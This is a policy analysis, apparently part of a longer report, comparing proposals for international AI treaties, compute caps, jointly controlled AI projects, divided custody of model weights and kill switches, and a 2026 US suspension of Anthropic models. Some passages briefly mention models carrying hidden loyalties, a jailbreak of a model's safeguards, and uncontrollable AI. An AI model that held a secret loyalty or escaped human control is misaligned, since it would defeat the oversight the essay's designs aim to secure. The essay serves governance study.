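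Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris have suggested speeding up safety research by having closely guarded AI systems do it, even if the systems cannot be trusted. A year of such work might equal ten years of human effort. Scher and colleagues accept that this might succeed if done very cautiously but call it an irresponsible gamble. If it did succeed, a pause of a year or two would be enough, and a halt lasting decades would be a very serious mistake. The case for some limit requires only a real chance that the systems will be uncontrollable and no good way to recover afterwards. How strict the limit should be and how long it should last are much less certain.

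### From calls for an agency to draft limits

In mid-2023 the UN Secretary-General, the Pope, several companies and some academics called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, mostly without saying what it would do. Two papers that year classified the possible institutions. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four bodies, which would build scientific consensus, set and monitor standards, spread access to advanced systems, or pool safety research. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, in a literature review for what is now the Institute for Law & AI, sorted proposals into seven types, one of which was for enforcing standards and restrictions. Both papers treated limits as one function among several, and neither drafted a treaty. Later proposals specify more clearly what states would give up.

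### A framework convention with later protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, suggests the loosest design but includes no treaty text. In a framework convention, states first sign a general treaty with shared aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols with firm duties, as they did for climate change. This approach is attractive because it could be faster, since a dispute over one protocol need not hold up the others.

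Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a protocol on public safety that sorts AI systems into four tiers of global risk. Systems of negligible risk would face no common rules. Those of manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards, for example after outside safety tests and proof that the model weights would be hard to steal. Only an international joint laboratory could build and run systems of higher but still tolerable risk. Nobody could build a system of unacceptable risk until better safety methods had reduced the risk.

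A council of states would set the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would advise it by assessing types of system, and would revise its ratings as evidence came in. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. After a breach, the agency would recommend a response to member states, an adjudicator could propose penalties, and the council would decide on enforcement, including sanctions, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify. Lifting a limit would not require a new treaty, because a system would move to a lower tier when the commission and council accepted that its risk had fallen.

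Cass-Beggs and colleagues want politicians to decide how much risk is tolerable and scientists to work out which systems exceed it. Their proposal sets no threshold in FLOP. They point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate this chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from decades of operating records. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems more capable than those already built.

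Where scientists disagree, the protocol would rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range, which could make even the loosest design very strict in practice. Many researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superhuman AI at 10% or more. The council would have to ban superhuman AI immediately if it counted their estimates as reasonable, but might ban nothing if it excluded them. The choice of experts would therefore matter about as much as the treaty. States might also sign the convention, which requires little of them, and never agree on the protocol. Global emissions are higher now than in 1992, when governments adopted the climate convention.

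### An agency that controls access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that national regulators require companies to give notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and submit a risk assessment. In time, companies might also need approval before starting such a run. Regulators would block only runs whose risks they could not accept. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would align the national rules, monitor compliance and promote the technology.

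The penalty comes from a companion treaty, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not avoid the penalty for long by stockpiling them. It could regain access by complying again. The agreement would affect very few electronics, since only about one in 400,000 chips produced is of this kind.

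Some of the measures this plan would build on are in effect. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and California's Senate Bill 53 uses the 10²⁶ figure to define frontier models. But in January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order that Belfield took as a starting point. The agency and the chips agreement are only proposals. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the international network of AI safety institutes.

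This design has two gaps as a defence against uncontrollable AI. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes China, so a leading developer would probably be outside it. The agreement would also be hard to enforce against the United States, which designs most of the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making the chips and could in theory withhold their part, but America's Asian allies depend on the United States for defence. The chips agreement is much better suited to stopping a smaller country from becoming a haven for unregulated training.

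Belfield also expects the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest systems. That keeps the burden on industry low, but better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to build a dangerous system today, a future developer could build it with less and fall further below the rising threshold.

### A halt at fixed thresholds

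Scher and colleagues propose stopping progress towards superintelligence altogether, possibly for decades. Their full draft agreement has 15 articles with commentary, though they say they are not experts in international law and treat their numbers as guesses. No government has adopted it, and they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and a hundredth of his threshold for scrutiny. Existing models could stay in use, but further training of them (post-training) could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to agree in writing before a run began. (The accompanying notes describe only a duty to report such runs, an inconsistency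 the draft needs to fix.) Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

To make the caps enforceable, the draft would also require every state, within 120 days, to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Chip factories would be monitored too.

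An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then send inspectors, demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also authorises "protective actions" as a last resort, which include hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

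These procedures have a serious flaw in the case that matters most, between the United States and China. The council must consent to any inspection on suspicion and to any finding that a state has broken the agreement. With two members and a consensus rule, either could block an inspection on its own soil or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft could copy that rule or bar the accused from voting, but either change might lead the two countries it needs to refuse to sign. Without either change, each would rely on its own intelligence services and on the threat of protective action, which the draft allows a state to take without asking the council first.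 Enforcement between them would then come close to ordinary deterrence.

A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, requires only three months' notice and doesn't require a departing state to give up equipment. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

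How the halt itself would end is less clear. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). There would also have to be consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The draft articles include none of these conditions and set no end date. They let the council amend the agreement by consensus and provide for a review conference every three years. China or the United States could therefore prolong the halt after everyone else thought it safe to end. The two could also agree to end it early, and no other country would have a vote.

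### How long the training cap would hold

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips so that somebody training in secret would need an impractically long time to reach the cap. The time depends on four quantities:

time = cap in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a fast format that stores each number in eight bits. Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves half that speed. Sixteen chips would then deliver 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. In the slower 16-bit format, they would take four years. Using FP8, the same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins, in 7.3 days.

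The cap on post-training looks weaker. At the same speed, a cluster that nobody had to register would pass 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Its owner could start with a downloaded model, since by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the main cap, many with public weights. More money would also make evasion quicker. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips, costing about $5 million at 2025 prices, would reach the main cap in 73 days if their owner could make them work together efficiently. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way, but inspectors would have to discover it.

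Better algorithms weaken all of these limits by reducing the compute a system needs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that compute needs fall threefold each year. Bullock and colleagues report about the same rate. The table applies the threefold rate to a system that needs exactly 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the agreement starts.

| Years after the start | Compute needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster that would still need two years |
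|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 731 days | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 244 days | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days | 0.2 of an H100 |

To keep the original two-year delay, inspectors would have to track individual chips within three years. A few months after the fourth year, the run would take less than 10²² FLOP and need no permission. Meanwhile, a run just under the main cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start. Progress may also come in jumps. The study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance that large would shorten the two-year delay to about 100 days.

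This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research, including work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. The threefold rate comes from a period when companies spent heavily and researchers published freely, so a ban would presumably slow it. If progress fell to a factor of 1.5 a year, the compute needed for the run would take more than 11 years to drop below 10²² FLOP. Nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress, and that affects how long the agreement could last more than the exact number of chips does. Without a research ban, governments would have to lower the compute cap repeatedly after only a few years.

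A higher cap is easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s would take 200 years to reach Belfield's 10²⁶ FLOP, so anyone trying to reach it secretly would need a very large cluster. But a higher cap permits more dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they judged models trained below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms.

The cap also doesn't limit how people use existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models did not obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. Developers have since released much stronger ones. If that judgement no longer holds, an agreement would also have to supervise the use of existing models, and Scher and colleagues expect this to be far more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

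### How far the nuclear comparison goes

All three designs borrow from nuclear arms control, and the two technologies are similar in some ways. Enriching uranium and training frontier AI both require scarce equipment, large buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear exports has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Nuclear practice also offers a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but which few states recognise. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

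Critics of the comparison with nuclear arms control object that inspectors cannot weigh or seal software. Belfield replies that training is a physical process even if its product is not. He is right about training but does not address what happens afterwards. A thief with a copy of the model weights can make as many more as he likes, which he could not do with a stolen bomb. An AI agreement therefore has to succeed before the model exists, while nuclear inspectors can still account for material years after a reactor has produced it.

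The amount of material is also much more stable in the nuclear case. For decades the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. If that figure had fallen threefold every year, as the compute for a given AI capability has, it would have been less than a kilogram after three years. Inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and power stations need much less enrichment than bombs do. But the same AI chip can run a permitted chatbot and train a forbidden model on the same day, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

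An AI treaty would also need a much higher success rate than the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Most people still consider the NPT a success because many more states might otherwise have built them. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so by their reasoning an AI treaty with the NPT's record would be a failure. They recognize this and call for stronger obligations than the NPT's, but it is harder to get states to agree to a more demanding treaty.

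Nuclear safeguards also took a long time to develop. The IAEA began work in 1957 with rules for research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on comprehensive inspections followed only in the early 1970s. Belfield finds this gradual growth encouraging, but it is less so if compute limits lose most of their effectiveness in four years.

Older treaties with numerical caps may be a better guide to the halt. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which each could check from a distance with seismographs. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, rival powers accepted limits below what they already had, as Scher and colleagues propose, and agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. The nuclear comparison supports the idea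 that states can control a scarce industrial input, but it gives little reason to expect them to do so for decades without a single failure.

### The cost of what states would forgo

The simplest objection to limits is that they would sacrifice cures, growth and better public services. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. To reduce these losses, the draft would keep existing models in use and allow specialised research in fields such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling. The technical body could also approve larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

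Those exceptions would help least with systems that are useful because of their general ability. A better general model might help a tax office, a hospital and a court at once, but the draft would prevent its development because such a model would also be a step towards superintelligence. Governments would not become as competent as Bullock and colleagues hope. They would also have to defend themselves with today's AI tools, although their attackers would mostly be held to the same level.

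Whether a halt is worth the economic losses depends on the chance of disaster and on how long the halt lasts. If the chance of extinction is 10%, very large losses are justified to remove it. If it is one in 10,000, or if two years of research would solve the problem, a halt lasting decades is hard to defend. The objection is much weaker against Belfield's agency, which would let most development continue and would promote access to AI for states that complied. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would adjust the restrictions to the risk and negotiate other protocols to share the gains, but their plan avoids the losses from a halt only if scientists can show that the next generation of systems is safe enough.

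### The power of the enforcer

Any body able to stop every dangerous AI project would have power that could be abused. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present race does. The research ban is one such path, because each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish forbidden work. The draft also allows monitoring of where former AI researchers live and work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A ruler who wanted to watch his country's engineers could claim that the agreement required it. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers who report breaches of the agreement, but this would not help researchers whose government used the agreement as a pretext for watching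 them.

Exceptions to the cap are another source of power, because whoever received permission to train above it could build a system that nobody else was allowed to match. The double veto helps limit this power, since Washington is unlikely to approve a large run for the Chinese army and Beijing would refuse one for the Pentagon. But it does not protect other countries from an arrangement that suits both. The council could amend the agreement without their votes, and a state that objected could leave only by giving up its large clusters. The halt would make middle powers safer from a foreign accident, but they would lose control of many of their own decisions about AI to Washington and Beijing.

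Belfield's agreement would give similar power to the states that make chips. He expects complaints like those against the NPT, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons but required other members not to acquire them. Countries that import many advanced chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent losing access under rules they had little part in writing.

States could reduce the danger by having different bodies inspect and decide penalties, letting emergency powers expire, and giving ordinary members a vote on amendments. Scher and colleagues provide for emergency powers to expire. Cass-Beggs and colleagues come closer to dividing the work, with a separate council, scientific commission, agency and adjudicator. The danger also depends on whether the enforcer has powerful AI of its own. An inspectorate without large computers can make mistakes or leak secrets,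 but it cannot turn superior AI against the states it inspects. The joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose could do so, because it alone would have the right to run the most capable systems still permitted.

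## Shared control of the most capable systems

Limits on dangerous AI do not determine who controls the strongest systems that remain legal. If one government or company owns them, every other state that relies on them must accept the owner's terms. Several researchers have therefore proposed that states build and run these systems together. No such project exists, and no government has agreed to start one. The most detailed plan includes a draft treaty in plain English, and the others are outlines.

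The case for sharing control is strongest for a government that has already automated much of its work. A tax office that hands its files to an AI system will eventually lose the clerks who used to handle them, so it can't quickly go back to working without the system. The supplier can then stop the system, threaten to stop it, or change it, for example so that it fails to detect one kind of intruder on a power grid. Officials with weaker AI might never notice the change. A contract gives limited protection because the supplier's own government can override it. Most countries could not afford to build a rival system. Belfield estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. To stay governable, a state therefore needs not only a right to use the system but enough control over it that nobody else can withdraw or redirect it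 alone.

This argument's weakest assumption is that a state needs the most capable system. A tax office could run an older model on its own computers, where no foreigner could switch it off. A cyber-defence agency has less choice, because an older model may be useless against attackers who have the best one. The argument is much stronger for defence than for routine administration.

### The 18-day suspension

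On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff, and gave no details of the security concern behind it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

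The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Only Fable 5 was unavailable to all users for the whole period. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

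The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order on these models the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The episode is good evidence that one government can withdraw a system worldwide within hours. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The supplier's goodwill did not preserve their access either. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to a similar request to restrict the first release of GPT-5.6, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

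The episode is much less informative about how badly a withdrawal would damage a state. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), so few ministries can have come to depend on it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, not to coerce another country, and Americans lost access too. The argument for shared control also rests on a more frightening possibility, that someone could turn a system against its users, and that did not happen here.

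A joint project might also have suspended Fable after such a discovery, but foreign governments would have had a vote on the decision, or at least a right to see the evidence.

### Four designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making a single, highly secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, the only place where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Its researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Many countries would join the ban on outside development, but only a few would take part in the most sensitive research. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), says that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues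 do not say how members would vote or who would hold the model weights, so it is hard to tell whether members excluded from the most sensitive research would have any control.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) fills many of these gaps, though it says that it is work in progress and that many of its details are probably wrong. It borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes the voting rules. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, another 8.5% was enough if members had not agreed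 after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the United States could then pass the decision with their votes alone, and the Europeans could delay it but not block it.

Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. The United States, its dominant member, accepted real limits on its power and later gave up its majority under a new agreement in 1973, which capped its share at 40%. But a communications satellite could not help its owner overpower the other members, so the United States risked much less by sharing control than a state would by sharing control of the most capable AI systems.

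The 2026 plan has nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

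The United States would therefore need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision, almost as much as all the other founders hold. This protection is fragile because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just above two-thirds. The only remaining check on the United States would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the draft treaty omits.

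Belfield would give allies less formal power. In his US-led partnership, they would share the cost and could raise concerns, but the US government would make the decisions. He thinks equal votes could cause deadlock or let allies outvote Washington. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which has had notorious cost overruns. Allies could leave if Washington ignored their concerns. That threat would be strong while the project still needed their money and chips, but much weaker once the AI model existed. He points out that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

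How allies get access to the finished model could matter more than their right to leave the project. They might use it remotely on American computers, or the project might send the weights to a licensed body in each country. Remote access could be cut off as abruptly as access to Fable was. A government with its own copy could keep using it during a dispute with Washington, but each copy would be another target for thieves, and its holder might retrain it to do something dangerous. Belfield proposes that international inspectors watch for this.

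The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is more ambitious, but it is one person's draft, posted on an online forum for comment. It extends MAIM, the sabotage-based deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. An international organisation would hold most frontier compute at a few remote sites, and states would use its models under monitoring and quotas. About 30% of the members could shut the machines down without the organisation's consent, and strong states could bomb the sites as a last resort.

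The draft's most useful idea is to give a minority the power to stop a system but not to start it. However, it does not show how to build a switch that the host country could not disable. It cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which had a working common market within three years of its announcement in 1950, as evidence that states could set up such a body quickly. But that community had only six members, all in western Europe, and did not need rival nuclear powers to join. The draft's author is also unsure whether using warnings of escalation to press states to cooperate would do more good than harm. Overall, the draft gives little evidence that states could make its ideas work.

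| | MAGIC | Intelsat-style project | US-led partnership | Multi-sovereign draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Member states support it jointly | US 52%, other founders 15%, later investors and other countries 33% | The US, allies and companies invest together | An international organisation controls most frontier compute |
| Voting | Not specified | Weighted by shares, with two-thirds needed for major decisions | The US decides after consulting allies | A strong executive, with votes by member states as a check |
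| Custody of weights | One secure site | Encrypted, with parts held by nine founders | US sites, perhaps with licensed copies abroad | The organisation's monitored sites |
| Access | Shared benefits, but restricted research | Members, with limited access for other countries that follow the rules | Remote access or national copies | Approved uses under quotas |
| Power to shut down | The consortium | Every founder has access to a kill switch | The US, while allies can only leave | About 30% of members, with strikes as a last resort |

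### Dividing custody of the weights

The Intelsat-style plan would make it harder for one country to take the model for itself. Engineers would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founding countries one share of the decryption key, so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. Six allies could then decrypt the weights without the United States, which Washington might refuse to accept.

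In 1979, Adi Shamir published what is now the standard method for splitting a key so that any k of n parties can recover it. For a 3-of-5 rule, the key is the number at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is y = x² + 2x + 7. The first three parties receive the curve's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. Together they can recover the key by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Any three points determine a curve of this type, but infinitely many such curves pass through any two. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so two parties learn nothing about the key. A higher k requires a more complicated curve.

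Seizing the model requires k shares, while blocking its use requires n − k + 1 parties to refuse. The table shows both numbers. It also uses illustrative chances of 10% that a plotter gets any given party's share and 10% that any given party refuses a legitimate request. The calculation treats the parties as independent.

| Rule | Shares needed to seize | Refusals needed to block | Chance of seizure | Chance of deadlock |
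|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.83% |

Requiring all 5 shares of the key instead of 3 of 5 makes seizure hundreds of times less likely, but it lets any one government stop the project. Requiring 6 of 9 makes seizure much harder than 3 of 5 does, and deadlock is no more likely. That advantage would disappear if the parties were not really independent. Some of the founders depend on the United States for their defence. If five of them always did as it asked, the United States would control the six shares it needed, and dividing the key would restrain it very little.

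A larger problem is that splitting a key protects a model much less when it is in daily use than when it is stored. To run the model, the computer has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. Some chips are designed to hide the decrypted data from their operator, but researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several such protections. Forethought proposes divided custody only "if technically feasible", and half of the project's computers would be in the United States.

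Members could instead divide the operating keys. The chips would run only with a permit signed by k of the n members, and each permit would expire after a few days. A government that seized the building could run the model only until the current permit expired, unless it altered the chips or copied the weights first. But if fewer than k members signed the next permit, every ministry using the system would lose access. Where hospitals or tax offices depend on the model, members might prefer long permits for existing services and short ones for new training or military use.

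A kill switch has the same drawback. In the Intelsat-style plan, it is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres. If each founder can use the switch alone, any of the nine governments could do what one did in June 2026. A leader who seized power in one of them could also threaten to cut off the rest. Requiring three governments to act together would reduce both risks but slow the response to a real emergency.

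Divided custody also does not ensure that the model itself is trustworthy. If its developers had built in a secret loyalty, all the members could follow the rules and still unlock a system that served someone else. The members would need independent audits to find such a loyalty.

### One project as the prize for a coup

The main objection to shared control is that it could create the danger it is meant to prevent. If only one project is allowed to build the most capable AI, no one else will have comparable AI to use against whoever captures it. The host government might take it by force, or executives at the company developing the model might use it for their own purposes. Forethought lists exclusive access as a risk factor for a coup, and access to this project's AI would be about as exclusive as possible. No outside developer would be equipped to detect whether the model was secretly loyal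 to someone.

A single project could fail without anyone plotting, for example if a faulty update reached every member's ministries at once. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising research could slow progress on safety, since several groups with different approaches would probably learn faster. More members also mean more people who could leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed Manhattan Project research to the Soviet Union. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought this could make the idea unworkable, because a multilateral project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading. If the technology did spread, states would have accepted the risks of a monopoly even though no monopoly existed.

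How much the objection matters depends on what one captured project could do. If each project has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands, then having only one project means a 5% chance that a usurper controls the world's best AI without a rival. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one is captured rises to 14%, but the chance that all three are captured is only one in 8,000. Three projects are much safer than one if the other two can contain the captured one, but more dangerous if a single failure is enough for disaster, as it might be with an AI system that nobody could bring back under control. People who mainly fear a coup therefore have good reason to want several projects, while those who mainly fear loss of control have more reason to want one.

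Supporters of a joint project reply that the realistic alternative may be a project run by one country, which would be even easier to seize and misuse. A president who already commands the army would need little more than obedient officials to misuse it, whereas each government in a coalition has a selfish reason to demand checks on the others. Belfield similarly ranks an allied project above both a national and a private one for resistance to misuse. This ranking is his own judgement, and he places the allied project last for feasibility. The argument supports a joint project over a national monopoly, but it is much less convincing when the alternative is several companies that are still close competitors. Forethought itself tentatively prefers an international project, but concentration of power is one of its main doubts about whether such a project would be better than well-regulated private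 development.

The project could also divide power internally. One country might host the computers while others held the keys, and several companies could build different parts of the system. In the Intelsat-style plan, half the data centres would be outside the United States. An American president who seized the domestic half would still have enough computing power to run a very capable model, so this safeguard depends heavily on working keys and kill switches.

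### Several projects with mutual access

A better safeguard against a coup would be two or three joint projects, led by different groups of states, that let each other use and inspect their best models. A group that captured one project would then face governments with AI of similar strength, and states that lost access to one project could turn to another. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a related arrangement, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that would each choose their own research, but warn that it would make security and control harder.

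The June suspension gives this idea some support. Anthropic's tests found that other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had alarmed the US government. Customers who lost Fable therefore had substitutes for at least some of their work. They might have had none if they had all depended on a single joint project. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both subject to US government orders, so a foreign government that split its work between them could still lose access to both through one decision. To avoid that risk, the projects would need to be under different governments.

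Several projects would bring back much of the competition that a single one is supposed to end. Forethought wants a temporary monopoly mainly so that developers can pause for months at a dangerous point without losing their lead. With three projects, each would have to trust the other two to pause as well. Mutual access would make this easier, because a project that fell behind could still use the leader's models. But its partners could withdraw that access in a crisis. To guard against this, each project would need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves more copies to steal.

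Countries outside these groups would have less protection. Under the Intelsat-style plan, a country that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The members could vote to remove these benefits. Forethought calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a broader group may not be feasible. A government without a meaningful vote could still keep an older model on its own computers for essential services and avoid relying on suppliers from a single country.

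## Reliance on national power, allied groups and deterrence

Emergency networks, treaties and joint projects all make a state depend on other governments. Many officials and analysts think a state would be safer relying on strong rules at home, a few trusted partners and the means to stop an enemy. Donald Trump defended this view before Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he accepted that AI has some bad elements that need careful handling, but said it could bring prosperity to people everywhere and that the United States would not permit any global regulation that might restrain it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called at the same meeting for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety.

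People who share Trump's view object that global institutions are slow. Comprehensive nuclear inspections took about 15 years to develop, much longer than a fixed limit on compute might stay useful. These critics also expect rivals to cheat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking. Each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work.

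Another objection is that enforcement could require worldwide surveillance. The draft halt from Scher and colleagues gives this some support, since it includes monitoring of chips, factories and researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and reject, a "hands-off" school that takes the worry much further. It opposes even American export controls on chips because it thinks they would concentrate power and make a world government possible.

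Finally, a capable state may protect itself better than an international agency could protect it. It can inspect the AI its ministries buy, divide command of its automated weapons and correct a bad rule within months. Its voters can also remove the people who wrote the rule. This argument is strong for misuse at home but much weaker for dangers that begin abroad.

### Rules at home

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a domestic alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The government would oversee the certifiers and could revoke their licences. This is attractive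 because a specialist body can revise a technical standard much faster than a legislature can. No government has adopted the full plan.

Developers might look for the most lenient certifier. Certifiers can lose their licences, which is meant to prevent this, but a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of one that had certified its country's leading AI companies. The plan also mostly targets misuse by customers. It offers less protection against a company's own executives, and still less against a president who controls the office that licenses the certifiers.

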